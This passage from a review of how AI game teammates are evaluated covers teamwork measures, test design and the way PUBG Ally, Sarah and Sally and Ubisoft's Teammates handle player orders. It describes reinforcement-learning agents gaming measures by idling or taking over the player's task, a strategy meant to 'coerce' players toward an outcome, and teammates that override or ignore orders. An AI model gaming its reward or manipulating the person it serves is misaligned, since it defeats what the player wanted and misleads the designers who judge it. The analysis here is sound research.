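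Only coordination and the variety of replies were better predictors than the final score in both columns. The variety of moves was better only when RandomBot was excluded, and discarding playable cards only when it was included, so the evidence for the discarding measure comes largely from a bot nobody would release. Many researchers use the score with other kinds of bot to judge whether an agent will suit unfamiliar partners, but that score had no predictive value once RandomBot was excluded. People gave low ratings to the two bots that scored highest on it.

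None of these correlations is strong. Without RandomBot, squaring them shows that coordination accounts for 11% of the variation in ratings and the final score for 4%. The comparison is also less secure than it might seem with 241 participants, because each measure from games between programs has only one value per bot, which leaves seven values to relate to the ratings. Three of the seven bots are versions of one method, off-belief learning, and players gave them some of the highest ratings, so anything those three have in common will correlate with being liked. For coordination, the researchers fitted a curve with a peak in the middle, which can fit seven values more easily than a straight line can.

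Siu and colleagues hope that such measures can eventually shape the reward for training agents, but they did not train an agent this way. Rewarding variety alone would be a mistake, since RandomBot had the most varied moves and the lowest rating. The best level of coordination probably differs from game to game. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose reward exists and suggest combining several measures with the score.

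A penalty for obviously bad moves looks safer. Players could click a button whenever a bot's move seemed questionable. Of the clicks after a bot played a card, 43% were for a card the bot knew would fail, and of the clicks after a discard, 13% were for a card it knew it could play. In the fitted line, the teamwork rating falls by 9 points for each additional percentage point of such discards. But every bot except RandomBot discarded a playable card on at most 0.5% of its turns, so the line extends well beyond the data, and a penalty would correct little. Measuring bad moves can also mislead, since RandomBot and another weak bot, HolmesBot, had the lowest rates of playing cards they knew would fail, because they usually lost before they knew much about their cards.

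For now, these measures are best used to weed out poor prototypes before paying people to test the rest, because a correlation among existing bots may disappear once an agent trains to maximise the measure.

### Counting how far teammates rely on each other

Of the ten measures above, coordination looks most like teamwork, but it covers only consecutive moves. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas et al., AAAI 2026) proposes a measure for longer chains. The paper describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Two actions are interdependent when one member's action creates the condition for the other's. For example, putting an onion on the middle counter allows the partner to pick it up.

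An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions:

1. The object contributes to the goal, as when the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves.
2. The object does not go round in a loop. The giver does not get it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

Passing one onion back and forth therefore earns nothing.

Thirty-six students, five of them in a pilot, played with four assistants that had trained with varied partners. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the team score and the number of constructive interdependencies rose together (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE, the highest-scoring assistant there, averaged 76 points with people but only 1.9 constructive interdependencies. Teams can also earn the same score with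 very different teamwork. COLE and the assistant from hidden-utility self-play both scored 120 points when paired with their own copies in Counter Circuit, but COLE's team had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other had 1.8.

The researchers also counted offers that the assistants did not take up. In Counter Circuit, the four assistants ignored between 70% and 98% of the objects people put on the counter for them, compared with about 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. This shows that a team can score high even when the assistant does not respond to its partner. It is less clear how many of the ignored objects were offers, because a player may put an onion down just to free their hands.

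A low count is also not a problem if the player wants to work alone. The measure shows how much two teammates relied on each other, but a designer still has to ask how much the player wanted that reliance. The share of the player's offers that were taken up is more useful here than the total, because it is based on something the player did.

Biswas and colleagues then added the measure to the training reward of three methods, with a weight of 0.3. Constructive interdependencies increased during training, and the task score stayed about the same. They did not test the retrained agents with people, who might have found that the agents often passed things that nobody needed.

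### Judging the assistant by the player's losses

Altruistic regret leaves the style of teamwork aside and asks what the player lost. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, define it for repeated games in which each partner has private preferences. It is the total, over all rounds, of

(player's benchmark payoff) − (player's actual payoff)

The benchmark is the Nash equilibrium (a stable pair of strategies) that is worst for the player, after excluding any equilibrium that leaves both partners worse off than another would.

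Suppose the player in the kitchen values working alone at 30 points on top of the team score, while the assistant's payoff is just the team score. If both work the line, each gets 80. If both work alone, the player gets 90 and the assistant gets 60. Both outcomes are stable, and neither is worse than the other for both player and assistant, so the benchmark is the lower of the player's two payoffs, 80.

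| Player | Assistant | Player's payoff | Altruistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | Works alone | 90 | −10 |
| Works the line | Works the line | 80 | 0 |
| Works alone | Waits at the line | 70 | 10 |
| Works the line | Works alone | 40 | 40 |

This is a better guide than the team score, which would put the line ahead of the player's favourite arrangement. But an assistant can reach zero regret by leading the player to the line and never supporting the plan the player prefers. The paper's own strategy is an example. The assistant imitates a human partner long enough to learn the player's preferences, then commits to a strategy meant to "coerce" the player into a response that gives them a high reward. The researchers prove a limit on its expected regret but have not tested it with people.

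The measure can also penalise good support. If working alone is worth only 10 extra points to the player, the player gets 70 points and the assistant gets 60 when both work alone. Both would do better on the line, so the benchmark is still 80. If the player insists on working alone, an assistant that supports that choice has a regret of 10, even though nothing it could do at that point would help the player more. To judge support for the player's plan, a designer should compare the player's payoff with the highest payoff the assistant could have secured for the player after the player chose that plan.

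All of this requires knowing the player's payoffs. An experimenter can set them by paying players to meet a personal goal, such as cooking soups without help. The regret is then easy to calculate, but it measures how well the assistant serves a goal that the experimenter supplied.

### How each measure can be gamed

Reinforcement learning produces the tricks below when they increase reward, without any ill intent. This is how the Honor of Kings agent learned to follow its player around.

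| Measure | Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | Take over the whole task, including the parts the player enjoys | The player's contribution |
| Player's contribution | Do nothing | The team score |
| Steals | Mark every target before the player can click on it | Asking players which targets they wanted |
| Completion of the player's plan | Nudge the player towards an easy plan before they state it | Recording the plan before the assistant moves |
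| Workload and frustration | Leave the player nothing to do | Questions about the player's own contribution |
| Forced choice | Throw away points to keep the two members' scores equal | The team score |
| Constructive interdependence | Pass every onion across the counter, even when carrying it is quicker | The time taken per soup |

An agent trained on a pair of measures may still find a trick that improves both. Designers can also game a measure without noticing. If they build 20 prototypes and keep the one with the fewest steals, they are more likely to keep one that avoids steals by idling. It helps to reserve one measure, such as the forced choice, for the final test.

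The designer's choice of rival matters too. Almost any assistant can win a forced choice if the alternative is bad enough.

### Setting up the test

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends using cheap substitutes for human teams while a design is changing quickly, and real participants when a system is close to release. For the kitchen, the substitutes can be scripts with known plans, one that always works alone and one that always goes to the line. An assistant that fails with these scripts is not ready to be tested with people.

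The test with people needs at least three comparison agents. The first should plan for the best team score, counting the player's catches or soups as well as its own. It is needed to measure how much score the new assistant gives up. The second should stand idle, because any measure on which an idle agent does well cannot be trusted alone. The third should use the same planner as the new assistant and pause just as often, but at random moments instead of when the player has claimed something. If players like this agent as much as the new assistant, they were responding to the slower pace rather than to the assistant's consideration for them.

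Every player should try the new assistant and one of the others, with half the players starting with the new one. If the new assistant always comes second and players improve by 10 points between their first and second partner, the assistant will look 10 points better than it is. Balancing the order cancels this improvement, but not habits carried over from a particular assistant. For example, a player whose first assistant stole from their pots may keep guarding them with the second. Comparing only what players did with their first partner checks for this, but uses only half the data.

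One short round with each assistant is too little to show whether it adapts to its partner. In *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people played repeated rounds with an agent. In each round, the person and the agent each chose one of three recipes without talking, and they succeeded only if they chose the same one. Two partners who pick at random will agree a third of the time, so a single success is little evidence of adaptation. Repeated attempts showed that the agent trained with adaptive partners did adapt.

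Players should not know which assistant is which. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people used the same computer mouse under different descriptions. Calling it AI raised the performance they expected but did not change how the interaction turned out. Neutral names are usually enough to hide which assistant is which. McDonald and Gonzalez also showed a fake waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds, as if the program were looking for a human partner, and asked people afterwards whether they thought they had played with one. When players are told also matters. In the Hanabi experiment by Attig and colleagues, 94 players learned whether their partner had been a person or a program only after the games, but before the questionnaires, so their ratings may partly reflect what they think of machines.

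Hiding the assistant's identity also hides its deference rule, which players may need to know to benefit from it. Testers can explain the rule in a second phase and repeat every measurement. The blind phase shows whether the behaviour is good, and the second phase is closer to what players will experience after release.

### How many players, and how much score to give up

If two thirds of players really prefer the new assistant, a conventional test needs about 65 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If only 60% prefer it, the test needs about 195. These figures are for one comparison, so comparing the assistant with three other agents requires three such groups.

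The team score needs a different kind of test. The designer wants to show that the loss is small, and a result of "no significant difference" does not show this, because a tiny study will nearly always produce one. The solution is to fix a limit before collecting data, such as 3 points out of 60, and to pass the assistant only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the loss lies below it. Suppose the difference between the two assistants varies from player to player with a standard deviation of 15 points. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of players is roughly

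(1.645 + 0.84)² × 15² / (limit − true loss)²

| True loss | Players needed with a limit of 3 points | Players needed with a limit of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 155 | 39 |
| 2 points | 1,390 | 87 |

A strict limit therefore takes a lot of data to test when the assistant really does give up some team performance. Longer sessions help, because averaging over more rounds reduces the variation. In the Honor of Kings matches, the 90% interval for the fall in win rate reaches about 11 percentage points, so the agent that served the player's goals would have failed even a generous limit of 10 points.

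The designer has to choose the limit, since no formula supplies it. For a game, the designer can ask players beforehand how many points they would give up to play their own way. For a rescue robot, the limit may have to be zero. The designer has to set the limit before collecting data, because a designer who has just watched players enjoy the new assistant will be tempted to accept whatever score it lost. The designer should also name one main measure of the player's experience in advance. With ten unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a false effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Siu and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the threshold by 18, the number of correlations they tested.

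The study needs separate results for skilled and unskilled players, because an average can hide opposite reactions. A beginner may welcome an assistant that takes over a pot, while an expert may resent it. A practice-round score sorts players better than their own opinion of their skill. Each group has to be large enough on its own, so the study needs 130 players instead of 65. Showing that the groups differ takes still more players, about four times as many as showing an overall effect of the same size.

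Paying players for each soup can undermine the test, because it gives them the goal of raising the score. An assistant that maximises the score will then seem to serve the players' own goals. A flat fee leaves them freer to cook the way they like.

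## How AI teammates in commercial games handle a player's orders

Companies that put an AI teammate in a game must decide how it handles a bad order, but they publish much less about this than researchers do. One of the most detailed accounts comes from a small puzzle game that a university researcher put online in 2015.

### A sidekick that waited for the best move

In *Sarah and Sally*, Černý (2015) wanted to know what would still be wrong with computer-controlled sidekicks if they played well. The player controls Sarah, a program controls Sally, and the two take turns. Each has to reach her own exit, and they must cooperate to do so. Neither can jump, but Sally can lift Sarah straight up. Either can pull a lever that rotates the whole level 90 degrees, which is the only way for Sally to get higher. Černý gave Sally a friendly character and powerful abilities so that players would feel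 she was helping.

Sally's program searches ahead for the most efficient sequence of moves that brings both characters to their exits. The levels are so small that it never had to examine more than 13,154 positions. It plans Sarah's moves as well as Sally's, assuming the player will always make the best move.

Černý had to adjust the penalty for each action by hand. At first, changing turns had a high penalty because players seemed likely to find it annoying. Sally then walked a long way to fetch keys that were close to the player. Černý removed this penalty and added one for turns in which a character did nothing. When the new penalty was too high, Sally lifted Sarah for no reason, so lifting had to have a higher penalty than doing nothing. The penalties for idle turns also affected who felt useful. Sally might do everything herself if the player's idle turns had a low penalty, and she might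 look lazy if her own had none.

Sometimes the player had a different solution in mind, either a longer one or one that would not work. Sally then stood still and waited for the player to make the move she had planned, which frustrated some players. After two idle turns with the same plan, the program treated this as a sign that the player was trying something else. At random, it sometimes had Sally lift Sarah, because this was usually what the player wanted and could almost always be undone. Otherwise Sally kept waiting. Černý left this in the game because it put Sally and the player on a more equal footing.

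Players completed five levels with Sally, then went on to three more and rated each of those three. In one of the three, picked at random, they controlled both characters. Twenty-eight people filled in at least one questionnaire, and 17 of them were game developers or AI researchers. After levels with Sally, players agreed in 93% of answers that she was helpful, in 88% that she acted intelligently and in 82% that they liked her, but they called her lazy in 31%. One player found it annoying to wait and work out what Sally needed. Another disliked that she went to her own exit before helping.

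Černý concluded that players had slightly more fun without the AI, perhaps because Sally made the puzzles too easy. Players agreed that the level was fun in 95% of answers after controlling both characters themselves, compared with 83% after playing with Sally. But the difference was not statistically significant, and strong agreement was more common with Sally (31% against 25%). Scoring the four possible answers from 1 to 4 gives nearly equal averages of 3.20 without Sally and 3.14 with Sally.

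A player who controls both characters has, in effect, a perfectly obedient assistant. Of the 20 people who rated such a level, nine agreed that it felt better to control both characters and 11 disagreed. Complete obedience therefore had no clear advantage, even over an assistant that sometimes refused to move. Comparing Sally with a version that adopted the player's solution would have been more informative, but players had no way to tell her their solution.

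### From a spoken order to an action

Players of commercial games usually give orders to AI companions with a hotkey or a wheel of fixed commands such as "attack" and "defend", according to *F.A.C.U.L.* by Wei, Yang and colleagues. PUBG Ally, an AI teammate from the South Korean company Krafton, takes spoken orders instead. It plays PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooting game in which players search an island for weapons and the last survivors win. Krafton tested it publicly from 17 June to 1 July 2026 in a mode called Ally Duo. Each player entered a match of up to 64 participants alone and received an AI partner named Ella, according to tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live*.

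Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son, Ally's research lead and project manager, explained the system in an interview published by NVIDIA, the chip company that developed it with Krafton. Suppose the player asks Ella to find a Beryl, a type of rifle:

1. A speech-recognition program turns the request into text.
2. A language model works out what the player wants. It has two billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on the player's own graphics card.
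3. The model calls observation tools, which look up facts in the game and return them as short sentences. Separate tools cover Ella's own condition, her teammate, nearby items and any fighting.
4. The model produces a spoken reply and chooses an action.
5. A behaviour tree carries out the action. This is a conventional game program that works through a branching set of conditions many times a second to decide what the character does next.

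The behaviour tree also handles movement, aiming and immediate responses in combat without waiting for the language model. Krafton had tried larger models that ran on remote servers, but their replies often came too late to be useful in a match.

Ella can also act without an order, because events in the game prompt the language model to make a decision too. She remembers players' preferences between matches, which is a simple way to support a player's plan because the player has to state a preference only once. After one tester asked her to look out for a Beryl, she started finding it in later matches without being asked.

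The language model fetches only the facts it decides it needs. It learned from a larger model to check the tools again rather than rely on earlier results, so its information should be up to date. But it can account for a danger only if it checks for one. If the player sends Ella to a house that an enemy is watching, and the model checks only for nearby items, Ella will presumably agree to go.

### When an order is dangerous

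Kim and Son gave no rule for orders that would get Ella killed or lose the match. In an October 2025 press release, Krafton described a teammate that fetches requested items and adapts to the player, but makes its own decisions about looting, combat and survival. In its announcement of the public test, NVIDIA wrote that Ally adjusts to the player's commands and the battlefield situation. Neither company said which comes first when the two conflict. Kim spoke about Ally again in November 2026. The AI and Games Conference's summary of that talk, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), lists lessons from training, evaluation and live use as the talk's topics, but does not mention such conflicts.

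The design suggests that Ella may well break off an errand to shoot back when somebody attacks her, because the behaviour tree reacts without waiting for the language model. Her survival would then briefly take priority over the order, even if nobody at Krafton had written a rule saying so. This is an inference. Kim and Son said that their team put a lot of work into deciding which layer handles what, but they did not say whether the behaviour tree can cancel an order or whether Ella returns to the order after a fight.

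The same reflex could also ruin a good plan. If the player tells Ella to hold her fire so that the two can stay hidden, the behaviour tree might still shoot at the first enemy that comes close and give away their position. To prevent this, the language model would have to be able to switch off the reflex in advance.

The language model determines how Ella responds to slower dangers. During a match, the safe area of the map shrinks, and players outside it lose health. If the player orders Ella to keep searching a house that will soon be outside the safe area, the model has time to warn the player, refuse or obey. Its response depends on its training, and therefore on what Krafton counted as good behaviour.

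Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, said in Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* that the team first scored versions of Ally with a weighted sum of measures of dialogue and action. Testers ranked the versions quite differently from what the score had predicted, so the team kept adjusting the weights to match what players valued. Lee did not give the weights, but if the measures include both following orders and doing well in the match, the weights partly determine which versions Krafton keeps, and therefore how Ella handles a conflict between the two.

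Krafton evidently wants more from its bots than winning. In July 2026, the head of its research on AI for games told reporters that players dislike bots that play too well (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*). The team was developing Ally at a range of skill levels, from a bot that just fills an empty place to one as good as a person. This fits Černý's suspicion that a sidekick can make a game too easy. But a weaker teammate is not necessarily more obedient, since Ella could aim badly and still ignore the player.

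### What the trial figures measure

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures for Ally, which describe different groups of players. Nearly 39,000 sessions in Korean gaming cafes provided training data before the public test. The net recommendation of +25.1 points comes from a survey of the public test, which covered 141 countries.

Krafton rented whole cafes and recruited over 1,000 players to collect the training data. Lee put the total at about 40,000 matches, or up to 40 per player. Because the company kept replacing Ally with improved versions during this period, the number of matches measures how much experience Krafton had to learn from, but not whether players liked the result.

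A net recommendation is usually the percentage of people who would recommend something minus the percentage who would not. A figure of +25.1 could mean 60% against 34.9%, or 40% against 14.9%. That supporters outnumbered critics is a good sign, but the respondents were not typical PUBG players. They had chosen to try an AI teammate, and they needed an NVIDIA RTX graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory. The figure also doesn't measure what they liked. Some may have enjoyed giving orders, while others may have been glad of any partner when their friends were offline. Without a second teammate for comparison, even a very high figure would not show whether players wanted Ella to be more or less obedient.

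### A prototype that needs the player's orders

The French publisher Ubisoft avoids much of the conflict through the design of the game. In November 2025, it presented Teammates, a short first-person shooter that it describes as an experimental research project (Ubisoft, 2025). The player, a resistance member, searches an enemy base for five missing teammates. Two armed AI companions, Sofia and Pablo, come along and respond to spoken orders. A third AI character, Jaspar, is only a voice and can point out enemies, explain the story, change the game's settings or pause the game.

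In an early scene, the player meets two enemies on patrol before receiving a weapon, and can only proceed by telling Sofia and Pablo where to take cover, whom to attack and when. The companions have no strategy of their own that could conflict with the player's plan. This works because a designer can place enemies so that the player has time to talk. Krafton can't do the same in PUBG, where the enemies include human players who can attack at any time.

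It is unclear what happens if the player gives a terrible order. Ubisoft says that the player's voice affects the outcome of the battle, so a bad order can probably lose the battle. But Sofia might object, or choose better cover than the player suggested without saying so.

Ubisoft's writers could decide how a teammate handles orders by setting what narrative director Virginie Mosser calls "fences". Mosser writes the story and the characters' personalities, and the characters improvise their lines within these limits. A fence could make a cautious character refuse a reckless attack, and the refusal would seem like part of the story instead of a fault in the program. But Mosser says only that the fences keep characters true to the game's world and their own motivations, and gives no example of a refused order.

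The companies' accounts support different levels of confidence about each design choice:

| Design choice | PUBG Ally | Teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives orders by voice | Documented | Documented |
| AI teammate acts without an order | Documented for looting, fighting and moving | Companions need orders in the early scene |
| Separate program handles fast actions | Documented | Not described |
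| AI teammate remembers preferences between matches | Documented, with testers' comments | Not described |
| Danger can interrupt an order | Inferred from the behaviour tree | Not described |
| A bad order can lose the fight | Inferred from the errands Ella accepts | Inferred from the player's effect on the battle |
| AI teammate can refuse an order | No rule in the interview or announcements | No rule in Ubisoft's account |

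The inferences come from how the companies describe their systems. Watching people play could settle some of them. For example, players could order Ella into enemy fire many times and count how often she goes. A few clips would not be enough, because the language model may respond differently each time it gets the same order.

### The missing comparison

Kim and Son mention that Krafton ran A/B tests of Ally, giving different versions to different players, along with surveys and large playtests. They don't say how the versions differed or what the results were, so it is unclear whether any test compared an obedient teammate with one that put winning first. Luo and colleagues, whose survey cites the Krafton team's technical paper on Ally, conclude that controlled evidence is still needed. Ubisoft has shared Teammates with a few hundred players in a closed playtest, but Luo and colleagues say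 the company reports no controlled study of the outcome.

Gao and colleagues' matches with Honor of Kings players show that a commercial game can support such a study. Krafton could randomly assign PUBG players to one of two versions of Ella that differ only in how they respond to dangerous orders. One would obey, and the other would refuse and explain why.

Measuring the effect on winning would take many matches because wins are rare. If 32 equally good pairs enter a match, each has about a 3.1% chance of winning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, Krafton would need about 7,000 matches with each version, even if every match counts as independent. The gaming cafes produced more than twice that combined total. Krafton could get an answer sooner by comparing how long the pairs survive, since every match provides a useful measurement. It could also ask players right after a conflict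 whether they were glad Ella obeyed or refused. If players disagreed, Krafton could make the choice a setting, like the controls that McDonald and Gonzalez gave their Overcooked players.
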